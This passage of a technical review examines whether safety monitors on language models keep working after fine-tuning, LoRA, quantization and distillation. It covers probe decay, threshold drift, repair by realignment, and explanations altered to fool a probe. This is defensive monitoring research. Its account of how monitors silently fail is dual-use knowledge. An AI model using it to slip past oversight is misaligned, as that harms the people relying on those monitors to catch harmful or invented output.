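Loss is measured in nats, and an extra 0.010 nats means the model gives the correct next token about 1% less probability on average. Across three random seeds, the 95% confidence interval for this increase ran from −0.015 to +0.034 nats, so it is not distinguishable from zero, but a 3% reduction in probability is also possible. For 512 words, the reduction is no longer negligible, at 13% to 18%.

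RECAP produced a working monitor for the chosen words. Dingeto trained an explainer network on each model and used a fresh probe to check the network's claims about which words had occurred. The probe ranked true claims above false ones with an AUC of 0.965 on the RECAP model and 0.823 on the control. Dingeto then changed true words in the explanations to false ones, picking the changes that best preserved the reconstruction score. The probe's AUC was still 0.952 on the RECAP model but fell to 0.508 on the control, about the same as guessing. RECAP gave no advantage for words outside the chosen list, so a developer has to decide before training what an auditor will want to know.

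### Fine-tuning without the heads

To test persistence, Dingeto took the 64-word model from the fourth row of the table, along with its control, and trained both for 2,000 steps on next-word prediction alone. The text was 131 million tokens of FineWeb, a collection of web pages. Both models had previously trained on the Pile, an older and more mixed collection. At each of three snapshots, Dingeto fitted new probes and scored them on held-out text.

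| Step | RECAP: chosen words, groups 1 / 2 | RECAP: word eight back | RECAP: words never chosen | Control: groups 1 / 2 | Control: word eight back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.983 / 0.992 | 0.991 | 0.808 | 0.768 / 0.796 | 0.115 |
| 250 | 0.827 / 0.849 | 0.320 | 0.805 | 0.769 / 0.795 | 0.151 |
| 1,000 | 0.806 / 0.823 | 0.180 | 0.810 | 0.771 / 0.795 | 0.118 |
| 2,000 | 0.789 / 0.812 | 0.169 | 0.802 | 0.770 / 0.793 | 0.136 |

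The "word eight back" columns give the share of correct identifications among the 64 words, and the other columns give mean AUC. RECAP had raised the AUC for the chosen words by about 0.2 over the control. That gain shrank by nearly three quarters after 250 steps and by about 90% after 2,000. The lead over the control in identifying the word eight back fell by 81% by step 250 and by 96% by the end. The first 250 steps covered 16 million tokens, about 3% of the number used in RECAP training.

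This is signal loss rather than drift, because Dingeto fitted new probes at each snapshot. (The same paper also has a case of drift, in which fixed probes failed while the information survived.) Training on FineWeb removed the extra readability that RECAP had trained in but left the readability that an ordinary model has, since the scores for the control and for the words never chosen hardly changed.

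These probes were all linear, so "lost" needs qualifying. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied image classifiers that used the background to tell water birds from land birds. Some ways of removing the background information defeated linear probes but left traces that a quadratic classifier could recover. Something similar might remain in Dingeto's model. In a trivial sense, information about the words can't be lost, since anyone can read them in the input, but a monitor for invented facts has no such fallback.

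The switch from the Pile to FineWeb might have caused the erosion, so Dingeto repeated the test with Pile text that the model hadn't seen. After 2,000 steps, the word groups scored 0.790 and 0.811 and identification was 0.151, almost the same as in the earlier test. Removing the heads was therefore enough to cause the erosion. If this holds more widely, the hospital couldn't protect the monitor by choosing training text that resembles the developer's.

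Each of these runs used a single random seed, so the exact rate of decay is uncertain, but the decline is unlikely to be due to chance. The AUC for the chosen words fell by 0.18 to 0.19, while the control's AUC never moved by more than 0.003, and the two runs on different text ended within 0.001 of each other. It is much less clear how far the result generalises, because no replication or larger version appears to exist. The fine-tuning learning rate was ten times the original run's final rate, and Dingeto reports no runs at a lower rate or with LoRA. A hospital that trains a small LoRA on a few thousand notes may do less damage to this kind of signal, but nobody has measured it.

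### Keeping the heads on

In another run on FineWeb, Dingeto applied the head loss at every tenth step. The word groups ended at 0.849 and 0.900 and identification at 0.891, and all three were roughly stable from step 250 onward. Dingeto describes this as retaining most of the decodability. Identification did keep 86% of its lead over the control, but the word groups kept only 37% and 55% of theirs. Dingeto also did not measure how this run affected language-modelling loss.

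Restoring the signal later would take longer than losing it did. In the original training, the head for the word eight positions earlier was still close to guessing after 400 steps. Dingeto concludes that decodability needs ongoing upkeep, and that maintaining it is better than restoring it.

The hospital could do this maintenance by itself for word targets. The head that detects the 64 words has about 49,000 weights, so it is easy to download, and a program could work out the correct answers from the hospital's own notes. For invented facts, someone would have to label examples, so the developer would need to supply labelled data, as it would for the replay method that did well in safety training.

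Such data might not become outdated quickly. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B to explain how its answer to a question would change if a hint were absent from the prompt. The training explanations described the original model's behaviour. At the same time, the researchers trained the model on other material, including ordinary chat logs, which changed its behaviour. Its explanations matched its new behaviour better than its original behaviour. In one test, the other material taught the model answers to nonsense questions, and it correctly explained its behaviour on those questions 90.5% of the time without having seen any explanations for them.

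This is the most similar work to RECAP on a larger model, and it suggests that a developer could publish one fixed set of explanations for users to mix into their own training. However, Guo and colleagues ran the explanation training alongside the other training and added a penalty for departing from the original behaviour, without which the effect disappeared. Their result is therefore comparable to RECAP with the heads on.

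A cruder option is to freeze every layer up to the one the probe reads. The activations at that layer then can't change for a given input, so even the old probe keeps its accuracy on the same kind of text. For a probe at layer 6 of Pythia-160M, this leaves only half of the model's twelve layers trainable. As with EWC, the later layers could still stop using the signal.

### Did the signal decay because the model didn't use it?

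Patching is one way to measure whether a model relies on a signal. It replaces an activation with one from a different input and checks how much the output changes. Dingeto reports that patching the layer that the heads read "barely moves behavior", with an effect of about 0.003. The paper gives no unit or procedure for this figure, so we can conclude little more than that the effect is very small. A small effect is plausible because a transformer can access earlier words directly, so an extra record of them at the current position would add little to its predictions.

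This suggests that instilled signals may decay when the model has no use for them, a hypothesis Dingeto did not test. Something besides disuse must erase them, because the gradient would not change a signal that had no effect on the loss.

Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, is far too slow to explain the forgetting. At the settings Dingeto used to train the RECAP model, a weight that received no gradient would shrink by a millionth per step, or 0.2% in 2,000 steps. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) studied a different kind of forgetting, in language models trained on new material such as Korean text, and found that switching off weight decay made essentially no difference there either.

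The end of the joint training offers a better candidate. If training with the heads has converged, the two gradients with respect to the model's weights cancel:

∇L_LM = −w ∇L_head

Once the heads are removed, a gradient step of size η on L_LM alone changes the weights by −η∇L_LM, which equals +ηw∇L_head, the direction in which the heads' error grows fastest. So if readability makes the language model even slightly worse, by too little for a benchmark to detect, ordinary training starts to undo it immediately. This fits the finding that the source of the text didn't matter. But the equation holds exactly only at convergence, and it doesn't predict how fast or how far the reversal goes.

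Interference between features is another possibility. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simple linear model in which each feature has a direction in activation space and later computation reads the activations through "readout" directions. In this model, a feature that never occurs in the new data gets no gradient and survives, but one that occurs without being useful for the new task adds noise to the readouts that pick it up, and training removes that noise.

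For example, take a useless feature with the direction (1, 1) and a fixed readout along (1, 0). The feature wrongly adds 1 to the output, and gradient descent on its direction moves it to (0, 1), where the readout no longer picks it up but a probe still could. If there is also a readout along (0, 1), training pushes the feature to (0, 0) and nothing is left to probe. A real layer has many readouts, so there are few directions in which a useless feature could survive. Features that stayed active but uninformative also fared worst in the simulations by Masip and colleagues. The 64 chosen words occur in nearly any English text, so their features would be active all the time. However, training should push only weakly on a feature that barely affects the output, and Dingeto's patching figure suggests the push would be very weak.

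Older experiments give the disuse hypothesis some support. In *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), Hermann and Lampinen trained image classifiers to recognise only an object's shape, only its texture or only its colour. The properties a classifier didn't need became harder to decode than in an untrained network, though decoding accuracy stayed above chance. *How transfer learning impacts linguistic knowledge in deep NLP models?* (2021) reports that the language models RoBERTa and XLNet lost much of the grammatical information in their upper layers after fine-tuning, and that the loss depended on whether the new task needed that information.

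But many unused signals do persist. *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (2020) found that most grammatical information was still available after fine-tuning, even where the model's predictions may not have used it. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) studied the Pythia family, to which Dingeto's model belongs, and found directions that were readable long before they affected the output. At most model sizes and training stages, they did not affect it at all. When Fel and colleagues trained models of up to 32 billion parameters not to rely on a concept, or not to express it, refitted linear probes could still recover it in most settings. *Lost or Hidden?* (Filus, Corizzo and colleagues, 2026) found that many features that seemed to vanish from image networks during later tasks came back after a simple linear correction, although features became harder to decode as tasks accumulated.

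A narrower hypothesis fits these results better, namely that further training erodes the readability that ordinary training wouldn't have produced. The grammatical information in BERT came from ordinary training, and so did the AUC of about 0.8 for words that RECAP never touched. Only the extra readability for the chosen words depended on the heads, and that was all that disappeared. The losses in RoBERTa and XLNet fit less well, so this too remains a guess.

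If it is right, the results for the 64 words may understate how readable safety properties stay, because models seem to represent some of those properties without being trained to make them readable. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) used probes for harmfulness and dishonesty as a training signal in models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Afterward, newly trained probes could read both properties about as well as before. But these probes were tested right after that training, with no later stage in which a user trained the model on something else.

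An experiment could distinguish these explanations by applying RECAP to two facts with the same initial AUC, one that the model needs for its predictions and one that it doesn't. If disuse matters, the AUC for the unneeded fact should fall faster after the heads are removed. Using something like "this statement has no basis in the source text" as one of the facts would also show whether the result for common words extends to something a hospital would want to monitor.

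## Fixed probes after LoRA fine-tuning and quantization

Dingeto deliberately trained RECAP's signals into the model, and they faded even for refitted probes. Most monitors instead use a fixed probe to read a signal that ordinary training left in the activations. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Evan Duan of the University of Michigan tested how such probes perform after LoRA fine-tuning and compression, two changes that users often make to open models.

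Duan used Google's Gemma-2-2B-it and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to build four monitors, each a linear probe that classifies a prompt from the activation at its last token. One monitor detects harmful requests and another detects personal data. The "refusal" monitor separates unsafe requests from safe ones that merely sound unsafe, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. The "high-stakes" monitor separates high-stakes from low-stakes situations in prompts built from templates. Duan had at most 1,000 labelled prompts for each monitor and used 70% of them for training.

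For each of four monitors on two models, Duan fitted five probes at each of six layers, using a different random 85% of the training prompts for each probe. Duan then tested the frozen probes on twelve modified versions of each model. This would give 2 × 4 × 6 × 5 × 12 = 2,880 combinations, or cells, but three of the compressed versions weren't available for Gemma, which left 2,520.

### The twelve modified versions

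Five of the twelve were quantized, meaning they stored the model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory. *When Flat Minima Fail* (2026) describes a common 8-bit scheme. For each row of a weight matrix, the scheme divides the largest absolute weight by 127 to get a step size, then rounds every weight in the row to the nearest multiple of that step. If the largest weight is 0.635, the step is 0.005 and a weight of 0.1234 becomes 0.125. No weight changes by more than half a step. A 4-bit format has only 16 levels, so its errors are larger. Two of Duan's versions used sample text to choose the rounding, and another rounded the activations as well as the weights.

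The other seven versions were fine-tuned. For each model, Duan trained one LoRA on general instructions, one on refusing unsafe requests and one on rewriting text to remove personal data. In three more versions, the same LoRAs were merged into the model by permanently adding *BA* to *W*. The seventh was also trained on safety data, but with QLoRA, which trains a LoRA on top of a 4-bit model.

### How often the probes failed

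Duan set two criteria before the full run. A *large drop* is a fall in AUC of at least 0.05, and a probe is *unusable* if its AUC ends below 0.70. A probe whose AUC falls from 0.98 to 0.92 has had a large drop but is still usable.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | Large drop | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit and 4-bit quantization | 480 | −0.002 | 1.46% | 0% |
| Quantization with rounding fitted to sample text | 240 | −0.006 | 3.33% | 0% |
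| Quantization of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.83% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.33% | 13.75% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.19% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

Merging the LoRA adapter made no difference, as expected, because *W* + *BA* is the same matrix either way. At every cutoff from 0.03 to 0.07 for a large drop, fewer than 7% of the quantized cells had one, compared with more than 35% for every kind of fine-tuning.

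Duan's explanation is that quantization methods are designed to preserve what the model computes, while fine-tuning is not designed to preserve the arrangement of its activations. The geometry of high-dimensional spaces probably helps too. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, calculate that a random direction in 4,096 dimensions has an average absolute cosine of only about 0.012 with a probe's direction. If rounding errors shift the activations in roughly random directions, nearly all of the shift is perpendicular to the probe's direction.

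Other papers report mostly similar results for quantization. *NeuroFilter* (2026) tested privacy probes on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model at 16, 8 and 4 bits, and they stayed above 90% accuracy at all but the earliest layers. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) repeated part of Duan's experiment on two Qwen models. Quantization changed AUC by less than 0.005 on the 7-billion-parameter model. On the 3-billion-parameter model, 4-bit quantization lowered AUC by 0.036, mostly at a single layer.

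The fine-tuning percentages are less reliable than the count of 1,680 cells suggests, because those cells come from only eight trained adapters, four for each model, and the five probes in each group share their test prompts. Retraining the safety LoRA with other random seeds changed the median AUC loss by at most 0.024, so the result wasn't specific to one run. But eight adapters are a small sample of what users might train, and the paper doesn't state how long these adapters were trained.

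Duan calls QLoRA the most damaging update, but this comparison is also uneven, because the QLoRA row covers only safety training and the LoRA row averages three kinds of training. Bakker and Louizos trained both on the same refusal data, with 256 or 512 examples, and their results give no reason to think that QLoRA is worse. On the smaller model, ordinary probes lost 9.3 and 9.8 points after QLoRA and 9.7 and 8.0 after LoRA. On the larger model, they lost 4.8 and 5.8 points after QLoRA and 8.1 and 5.1 after LoRA.

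### Which monitors were fragile

The next table covers all of Duan's updates, including quantization.

| Monitor | Median AUC on the original model | Large drop | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 0.85 | 57.1% | 28.4% |
| Harmful requests | 0.95 | 35.9% | 4.3% |
| High stakes (synthetic) | 0.98 | 21.0% | 4.0% |
| Refusal | 0.99 | 7.9% | 0% |

Quantization caused only 16 of the 768 large drops, so including it understates the effect of fine-tuning. Among the fine-tuned cells alone, between 82% and 86% of the personal-data probes had a large drop. 43% became unusable, partly because these probes started at 0.85 and a smaller drop was enough to make them unusable. This is a concern for a hospital, whose discharge notes are full of personal data.

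One of the three training sets taught the model to handle personal data differently. This might also have moved the signal, but it can't be the whole explanation, because in a later test the personal-data probes lost 0.13 to 0.15 under each of three kinds of fine-tuning, including safety training. Duan suggests that the presence of particular names or numbers is a narrow feature that varies little across activations, so fine-tuning displaces it more easily than a broad feature like harmfulness, but nobody has tested this.

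The refusal monitor's stability is surprising, because the safety LoRA trained the model on refusals. Other refusal probes may not be as stable. Bakker and Louizos used the same collection of safe and unsafe prompts and one of the same models, and their ordinary probes lost 5 to 10 points after refusal training. Their training data differed from Duan's, and they report averages where Duan reports medians, but neither difference obviously explains the gap. A hospital therefore shouldn't assume that it can safely leave a refusal probe unchanged.

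### How a probe can fail while the signal survives

A small example shows how a frozen probe can fail with no loss of information. Suppose that harmful and harmless prompts differ along one direction in activation space. Harmless prompts average −1 along it and harmful ones +1, and each group has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. Fine-tuning then turns the direction that separates the groups by an angle θ, while the frozen probe keeps reading the old one. Along the old direction, the group averages are now only 2 cos θ apart, and the spread is still 1. The probe's AUC is

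AUC = Φ(√2 · cos θ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

| Turn | Gap between the averages, as the frozen probe reads it | AUC, frozen probe | AUC, refitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2.00 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 30° | 1.73 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| 60° | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| 90° | 0 | 0.50 | 0.92 |

The groups are equally far apart in every row, so a refitted probe always gets back to 0.92. In this example, a turn of about 37° greatly lowers the frozen probe's score, and a turn of about 68° makes the probe unusable.

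*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found turns of roughly this size when it fitted probes to successive versions of the open model OLMo. The cosine between the base model's probe direction and those of later versions was 0.72 in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.83 in the 32-billion one, or angles of about 44° and 34°. Among the later versions, the cosine was at least 0.998. But real activations don't spread equally in all directions, so two probes can point in rather different directions and still rank prompts in much the same order. The next section describes some probes on distilled models that do this.

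### Evidence that the signal moved

Duan refitted probes on the changed models in 42 cells and calculated the fraction of the lost AUC that refitting recovered. The median was 0.981. For example, if a probe's AUC had fallen from 0.95 to 0.80, recovering that fraction would bring it to 0.947. This suggests drift in the typical case, though a median doesn't rule out some real loss in the worst cells.

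Dingeto's refitted probes recovered much less, perhaps because that signal had been trained into the model. Nobody had trained Gemma or Qwen to make harmfulness or personal data readable, so Duan's benchmark can't show whether a trained-in signal would drift or disappear after LoRA fine-tuning.

It also mainly tests probes that read prompts, whereas the hospital's monitor reads activations while the model writes. In a check on 12 cells, probes that read the model's response lost 0.082 of AUC, against 0.030 for probes that read the prompt. *Represented but misread* (2026) found a similar contrast when it moved probes for a text's authorship from base models to their finished versions. At positions within the text, the old probes lost at most 0.15 standard deviations of separation on average, which is small next to the 2 in the example above. They transferred less well at the position where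 the model forms its answer. Refitted probes also did worse there in four of six model families on at least one set of texts, so some of the signal was lost. A monitor of the model's own statements may therefore be harder to repair than one that screens prompts.

### Repair without labels

Duan also tried a cheaper repair than refitting, which needs only ordinary texts and both versions of the model:

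1. Run the same texts through the original and the modified model and record both activations for each text.
2. Fit a matrix *A* that turns each modified activation into something close to its original.
3. From then on, multiply every new activation by *A* before giving it to the frozen probe.

In the rotation example with a 60° turn, *A* would turn the activations back, and the AUC would return to 0.92. The texts need no labels because the pairing alone shows where each activation used to be. *A* can only recover information that is still in the modified activations, so a successful repair is further evidence of drift.

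Duan tested this on 216 cells. In 105 of them the probe hadn't degraded enough to need repair, and the method repaired all of the other 111. A repair counted if it recovered half of the lost AUC or brought the AUC above 0.70. This standard is lenient, since a probe that had fallen from 0.95 to 0.65 would pass at 0.71. The two monitors that had degraded most recovered much more than the standard required. Personal-data probes returned to 0.853–0.861, compared with 0.855 originally, and harmfulness probes to 0.954–0.958, compared with 0.951. Random rotations and maps fitted on mismatched pairs of texts made the probes worse, so the repair depended on correctly paired texts.

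The hospital has what it needs for this because it downloaded the original model. If it hasn't merged its LoRA, it can also get the original back by switching *BA* off. But someone there has to know that the monitor may need repair. A clinic that later downloads the hospital's merged model would also have to find out which original model it came from and get a copy.

For monitors like Duan's, which classify the prompt, an even simpler option is to run each prompt through the original model as well and apply the old probe to that model's activations. This takes extra computation, but the probe needs no repair. It can't replace a monitor that detects invented statements, because the original model's activations don't necessarily reveal what the modified model is about to make up.

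Bakker and Louizos offer a way to prevent some of the damage. Their probe reads the angles between an activation and the activations of a fixed set of reference examples, rather than the activation itself, and it uses six layers together. After the same fine-tuning that made ordinary probes lose 5 to 10 points, this probe lost 0.1 to 1.2 points on the larger model and 3.3 to 4.2 on the smaller one. Keeping the reference activations from the original model worked about as well as recomputing them, or better, so a developer could ship them with the probe and the hospital wouldn't have to do anything. But using the angles at a single layer did worse than an ordinary probe on the larger model, so much of the benefit may come from reading several layers at once.

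### A good AUC with the wrong threshold

All of these results use AUC, which doesn't depend on the monitor's threshold. In the example above, a developer who accepts false alarms on 1% of harmless prompts would set the threshold at 1.33 and catch 37% of harmful ones. Now suppose fine-tuning's only effect is to lower every score by 1. The AUC is still 0.92, but at the same threshold the monitor catches only 9% of harmful prompts. If fine-tuning raises every score by 1 instead, the monitor catches 75% but also flags 9% of harmless prompts.

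Shire and Kim found shifts like these in real models. They fitted probes for harmful prompts, set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones, and applied both unchanged to the next version of the model. In 18 comparisons between publicly released versions, the false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten and fell by more than half in one, but Duan's criteria flagged none of the 18. When Mistral's 7-billion-parameter base model became a chat model, false alarms rose from 1% to 15%, while AUC fell by only 0.006. Between two versions of that chat model, the share of harmful prompts caught fell from 74% to 37%, while AUC fell by only 0.004. The second case is the dangerous one for the hospital, because staff would just see fewer flags.

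Most of the ten increases came from turning a base model into a chat model, a much bigger change than a typical LoRA. Shire and Kim therefore also trained LoRAs on the Mistral base model, for 25, 100 or 400 steps. Across nine runs, the median AUC loss was about 0.009, a quarter of the loss Duan found, and they couldn't explain the difference. At the worst-affected layer, the false-alarm rate was about one and a half times its target after training on general instructions, and 10 to 21 times its target after training on a safety dataset. The safety training had moved harmless prompts slightly toward the probe's harmful side, while the general training had moved them nearly perpendicular to the probe's direction.

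This suggests that training on material close to the monitor's subject does more damage. If so, a hospital that trains a model on summaries may be especially likely to damage a monitor that detects invented statements in summaries. A short training run would not protect the monitor, since the damage in these experiments was largest after 25 steps. But each combination of data and training length was tested in only one run, and safety training hardly damaged the refusal probes in Duan's benchmark.

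A user can check the threshold with little effort by running a stored set of harmless prompts through the modified model and counting the flags. Across 156 combinations of update and layer, this count identified 94% of the cases in which the false-alarm rate had doubled or halved, while a rule based on Duan's AUC criteria identified 2%. The count also correctly cleared 89% of the other cases. Setting a new threshold on 1,000 stored prompts brought false alarms back to within about 2% of the target rate. The new threshold doesn't guarantee that the monitor catches as many harmful prompts as before, and the stored prompts must all be harmless. Replacing ten of the 1,000 with the highest-scoring harmful prompts produced a threshold at which the monitor caught fewer than 2% of harmful prompts.

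Realigning the activations does not replace this check. When Shire and Kim realigned their nine LoRA models, one method of fitting the map left the false-alarm rate off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all nine models, and another method did so in three.

### Predicting which probes will fail

Duan also tried to predict failures before testing the modified model. The predictor ranked cells by how much AUC they would lose, based on the type of update, the monitor, the layer, how well the probe did on the original model, and how the original activations were arranged. The scores below are rank correlations, where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is no better than chance. Duan compared the predictor with simple lookup tables, such as the average AUC loss for a given update and layer.

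| Kept out of the predictor's training data | Best lookup table | Best learned predictor |
|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| One monitor | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| One model | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| A whole family of updates, such as QLoRA | 0.58 | 0.72 |

The learned predictor beat the tables by the 0.05 margin Duan had set in advance, except on an unseen model. Someone with time to retest only 30% of the probes could use it to find as many as 38 percentage points more of the large drops. But most of its accuracy came from the type of update, the monitor and the layer, which gave a correlation of 0.67 by themselves. Adding everything else raised it only to 0.70.

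Duan recommends using the predictor to decide which probes to retest first, not to replace retesting. It is weakest on unseen models, which would include any model other than these two. For a new release, the developer could instead train a few typical LoRAs, test the probes on them, and publish a list of those that fail with the weights.

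## Probes and sparse autoencoders after heavier retraining

Some companies change open models much more than a short LoRA run does. The Chinese developer DeepSeek turned several of them into reasoning models by training them on 800,000 examples curated with its larger model, R1. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, the independent researcher Marios Tsatsos found that probes fitted on the original models worked about as well after this training, which suggests that more training does not always damage probes more.

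### Harmfulness probes on distilled models

DeepSeek used distillation, which trains one model to imitate the output of a stronger one. R1 writes out its reasoning and answer to a question, and the smaller model learns to predict that text word by word, just as the hospital's model learns to predict its doctors' notes. DeepSeek started from ordinary base models and used no reinforcement learning at this stage.

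Tsatsos fitted a probe on each of four base models to separate unsafe prompts from safe ones. The 450 prompts came from XSTest, the collection also used for Duan's refusal monitor. Tsatsos grouped safe and unsafe prompts that shared alarming words, and tested each probe only on groups left out of its training. Tsatsos then applied each probe unchanged to the distilled version of its model, and fitted a new probe there for comparison.

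| Base model | AUC on the base model | Same probe, distilled model | Refitted probe, distilled model | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 34.9° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 35.1° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 31.2° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 30.5° |

The last column compares the two models' "safety directions". A model's safety direction runs from its average activation on safe prompts to its average activation on unsafe ones. Distillation rotated this direction by 30° to 35°, but the rotation had little to do with safety, because directions that Tsatsos built from irrelevant labels, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", rotated by similar amounts.

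The result held on a second benchmark, OR-Bench, which was not used to fit the probes. AUC on OR-Bench changed by between −0.015 and +0.042, though it started at only 0.67 to 0.84. The result also held for the chat versions that the models' own developers made from the same base models.

### Why a fixed probe can survive a rotation

A turn of this size costs less than it might seem. In the rotation example in the previous section, a 30° turn lowered the frozen probe's AUC only from 0.92 to 0.89. The same reasoning predicts the old probe's AUC from the refitted probe's AUC and the angle θ:

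AUC_old = Φ(cos θ · Φ⁻¹(AUC_refitted))

The formula predicts about 0.83, 0.89, 0.89 and 0.93 for the four distilled models. The old probes scored higher than predicted on all four, most clearly on the maths model, where the prediction was 0.83 and the probe scored 0.875.

The formula assumes that the safe and unsafe groups stay equally spread out in every direction, which may not be true. Suppose the group averages are 2 apart along the direction the probe reads, with a standard deviation of 1. Retraining doesn't change that gap but adds one of 1.4 at right angles to it. The line between the averages turns by 35°, but the old probe's scores don't change, so its AUC is still 0.92. A refitted probe can use both gaps and reaches 0.96. If prompts vary more widely along the new direction, the new gap improves the refitted probe's AUC by less, and the old probe's AUC is higher than the formula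 predicts. Tsatsos found a pattern consistent with this, but calls it exploratory because it rests on four models.

The probes may also have transferred well because they partly respond to the wording of the prompt. A classifier given only the text, as short sequences of letters, scored 0.73 on XSTest and 0.64 on OR-Bench, where the weakest probe scored 0.03 higher. Retraining doesn't change the words in a prompt, and the new model still has to process them, so a signal that depends on the wording should be hard to lose. A monitor for invented facts in the model's own summaries would have less of this signal to use.

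Although the AUCs were stable, the probes' default threshold worked less well after distillation. At that threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's harmless but alarming prompts on the base models, and 38% to 68% on the distilled ones. Shire and Kim found the same kind of failure in other updates. They also describe an anonymous study of two model families in which updating an already post-trained model moved the threshold less than updating a base model did. By that result, the hospital would see a smaller shift if it started from a finished chat model.

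### Why LoRA broke more probes than distillation did

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, more than 40% of the probes had a large drop after LoRA fine-tuning. This light update surprisingly appears to have done more damage than the heavy one, but several differences between the two experiments could explain the gap.

The choice of monitor probably matters most. Duan's XSTest monitor was the most stable of the four, with a median loss of 0.005. The personal-data monitor was the most fragile, and Tsatsos tested nothing like it. But using XSTest doesn't guarantee stability, since the refusal probes that Bakker and Louizos fitted on it held up less well.

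Duan read six fixed layers, while Tsatsos used the training prompts to pick a good layer for each probe. The choice of layer probably matters little, because when Tsatsos also tried a simpler classifier at every layer of every model, its worst average loss after distillation was 0.030.

Another difference is that Duan wrapped each prompt in the model's chat format and read only the last token, while Tsatsos used plain text and averaged the last eight tokens. The last token in Duan's setup is the point where the model is about to answer, and the authorship probes in the previous section transferred less well there. No experiment has isolated the effect of these differences.

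Finally, Duan counted the probes that lost at least 0.05, while Tsatsos reported average changes. When Tsatsos fixed the layer in advance, the Llama probe lost an average of 0.019 after distillation across eight prompt groups. It lost 0.125 on prompts about historical events and 0.062 on prompts about privacy, and both count as large drops by Duan's criterion.

Neither experiment tested both distillation and LoRA, so they don't show that distillation is gentler. They do suggest that the amount of training is a poor predictor of whether a probe still works.

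Results after reinforcement learning are equally mixed. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos tested probes on the same base models after reinforcement learning alone. The models' activations had hardly changed, and the probes' AUC moved by at most 0.002. By contrast, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, followed a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model through reinforcement learning on code. They used a probe to identify which task the prompt had assigned to a given name. The frozen probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714, and a refitted probe reached 0.792, recovering about half of the loss. The other half appears to be real signal loss, but another series of refitted probes in the same paper shows no clear trend.

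### Which features moved in Gemma 3

A sparse autoencoder has thousands of features, so it can show much more of what retraining does to a model than a linear probe, which misses most of the changes. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, used autoencoders that Google had trained on its one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 chat model. Chopra fine-tuned all of the model's weights on each of four tasks separately: judging whether one sentence follows from another, solving school maths problems, refusing harmful requests, and calling software tools. Tool calling had 50 training examples, and the other tasks had 2,000 each.

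Chopra then ran held-out texts through the original and fine-tuned models and compared the results by cosine similarity, where 1 means two vectors point in the same direction. The table gives the values at layers 7, 13 and 22 of the model's 26 layers, with the largest autoencoders.

| Task | Activations | Autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence inference | 0.996 / 0.992 / 0.960 | 0.874 / 0.830 / 0.557 |
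| Maths | 0.996 / 0.993 / 0.968 | 0.894 / 0.909 / 0.708 |
| Refusals | 0.998 / 0.996 / 0.980 | 0.898 / 0.883 / 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 / 0.995 / 0.976 | 0.949 / 0.957 / 0.873 |

The model's activations barely changed, but its features changed a lot, especially near the output. Feature similarity for sentence inference was still falling when training stopped.

The two columns conflict less than they seem to. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.96 still differ by 28% of that length. A few coordinates with very large values can also dominate a raw cosine, which is why Tsatsos rescaled the coordinates before measuring angles. Autoencoders can exaggerate small changes. Each feature in these autoencoders has a threshold below which it counts as zero, so if the threshold is 1, a drop from 1.05 to 0.95 sets the feature to zero.

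To see which features had changed, Chopra identified the main directions in which fine-tuning had moved the activations. Chopra then pushed the original activations a typical distance along each direction and noted which features switched on or off. A language model sorted the ten most affected features per direction into seven categories, using short descriptions of what each feature responds to.

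The changes didn't clearly match the training task. At layer 22, features related to code made up 5 of the 20 listed after maths training and 4 of the 10 after sentence inference, though neither task involves code. After training on refusals, only 2 of the 30 features listed at layer 7 were related to safety, and none of the 10 at layer 22 were.

These counts are too small to support much, and they have no baseline. If code features are common in the autoencoder, some would turn up in any such list. Chopra also simulated the switches by pushing the original model's activations rather than observing them in the fine-tuned model.

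Chopra also concludes that safety training mainly affects early layers, because 30 features switched at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. But the method lists ten features for every direction it selects, so these counts only mean that it selected three directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. The similarity table doesn't support the conclusion either, since refusal training changed the features at layer 7 about as much as maths training did.

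*SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) reports a more targeted effect in a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. After fine-tuning on maths problems, most of the change at one late layer was in a small subset of features tied to specific abilities. This result may differ from Chopra's because the analysis ranked features by how far they had moved, but the models and autoencoders also differ.

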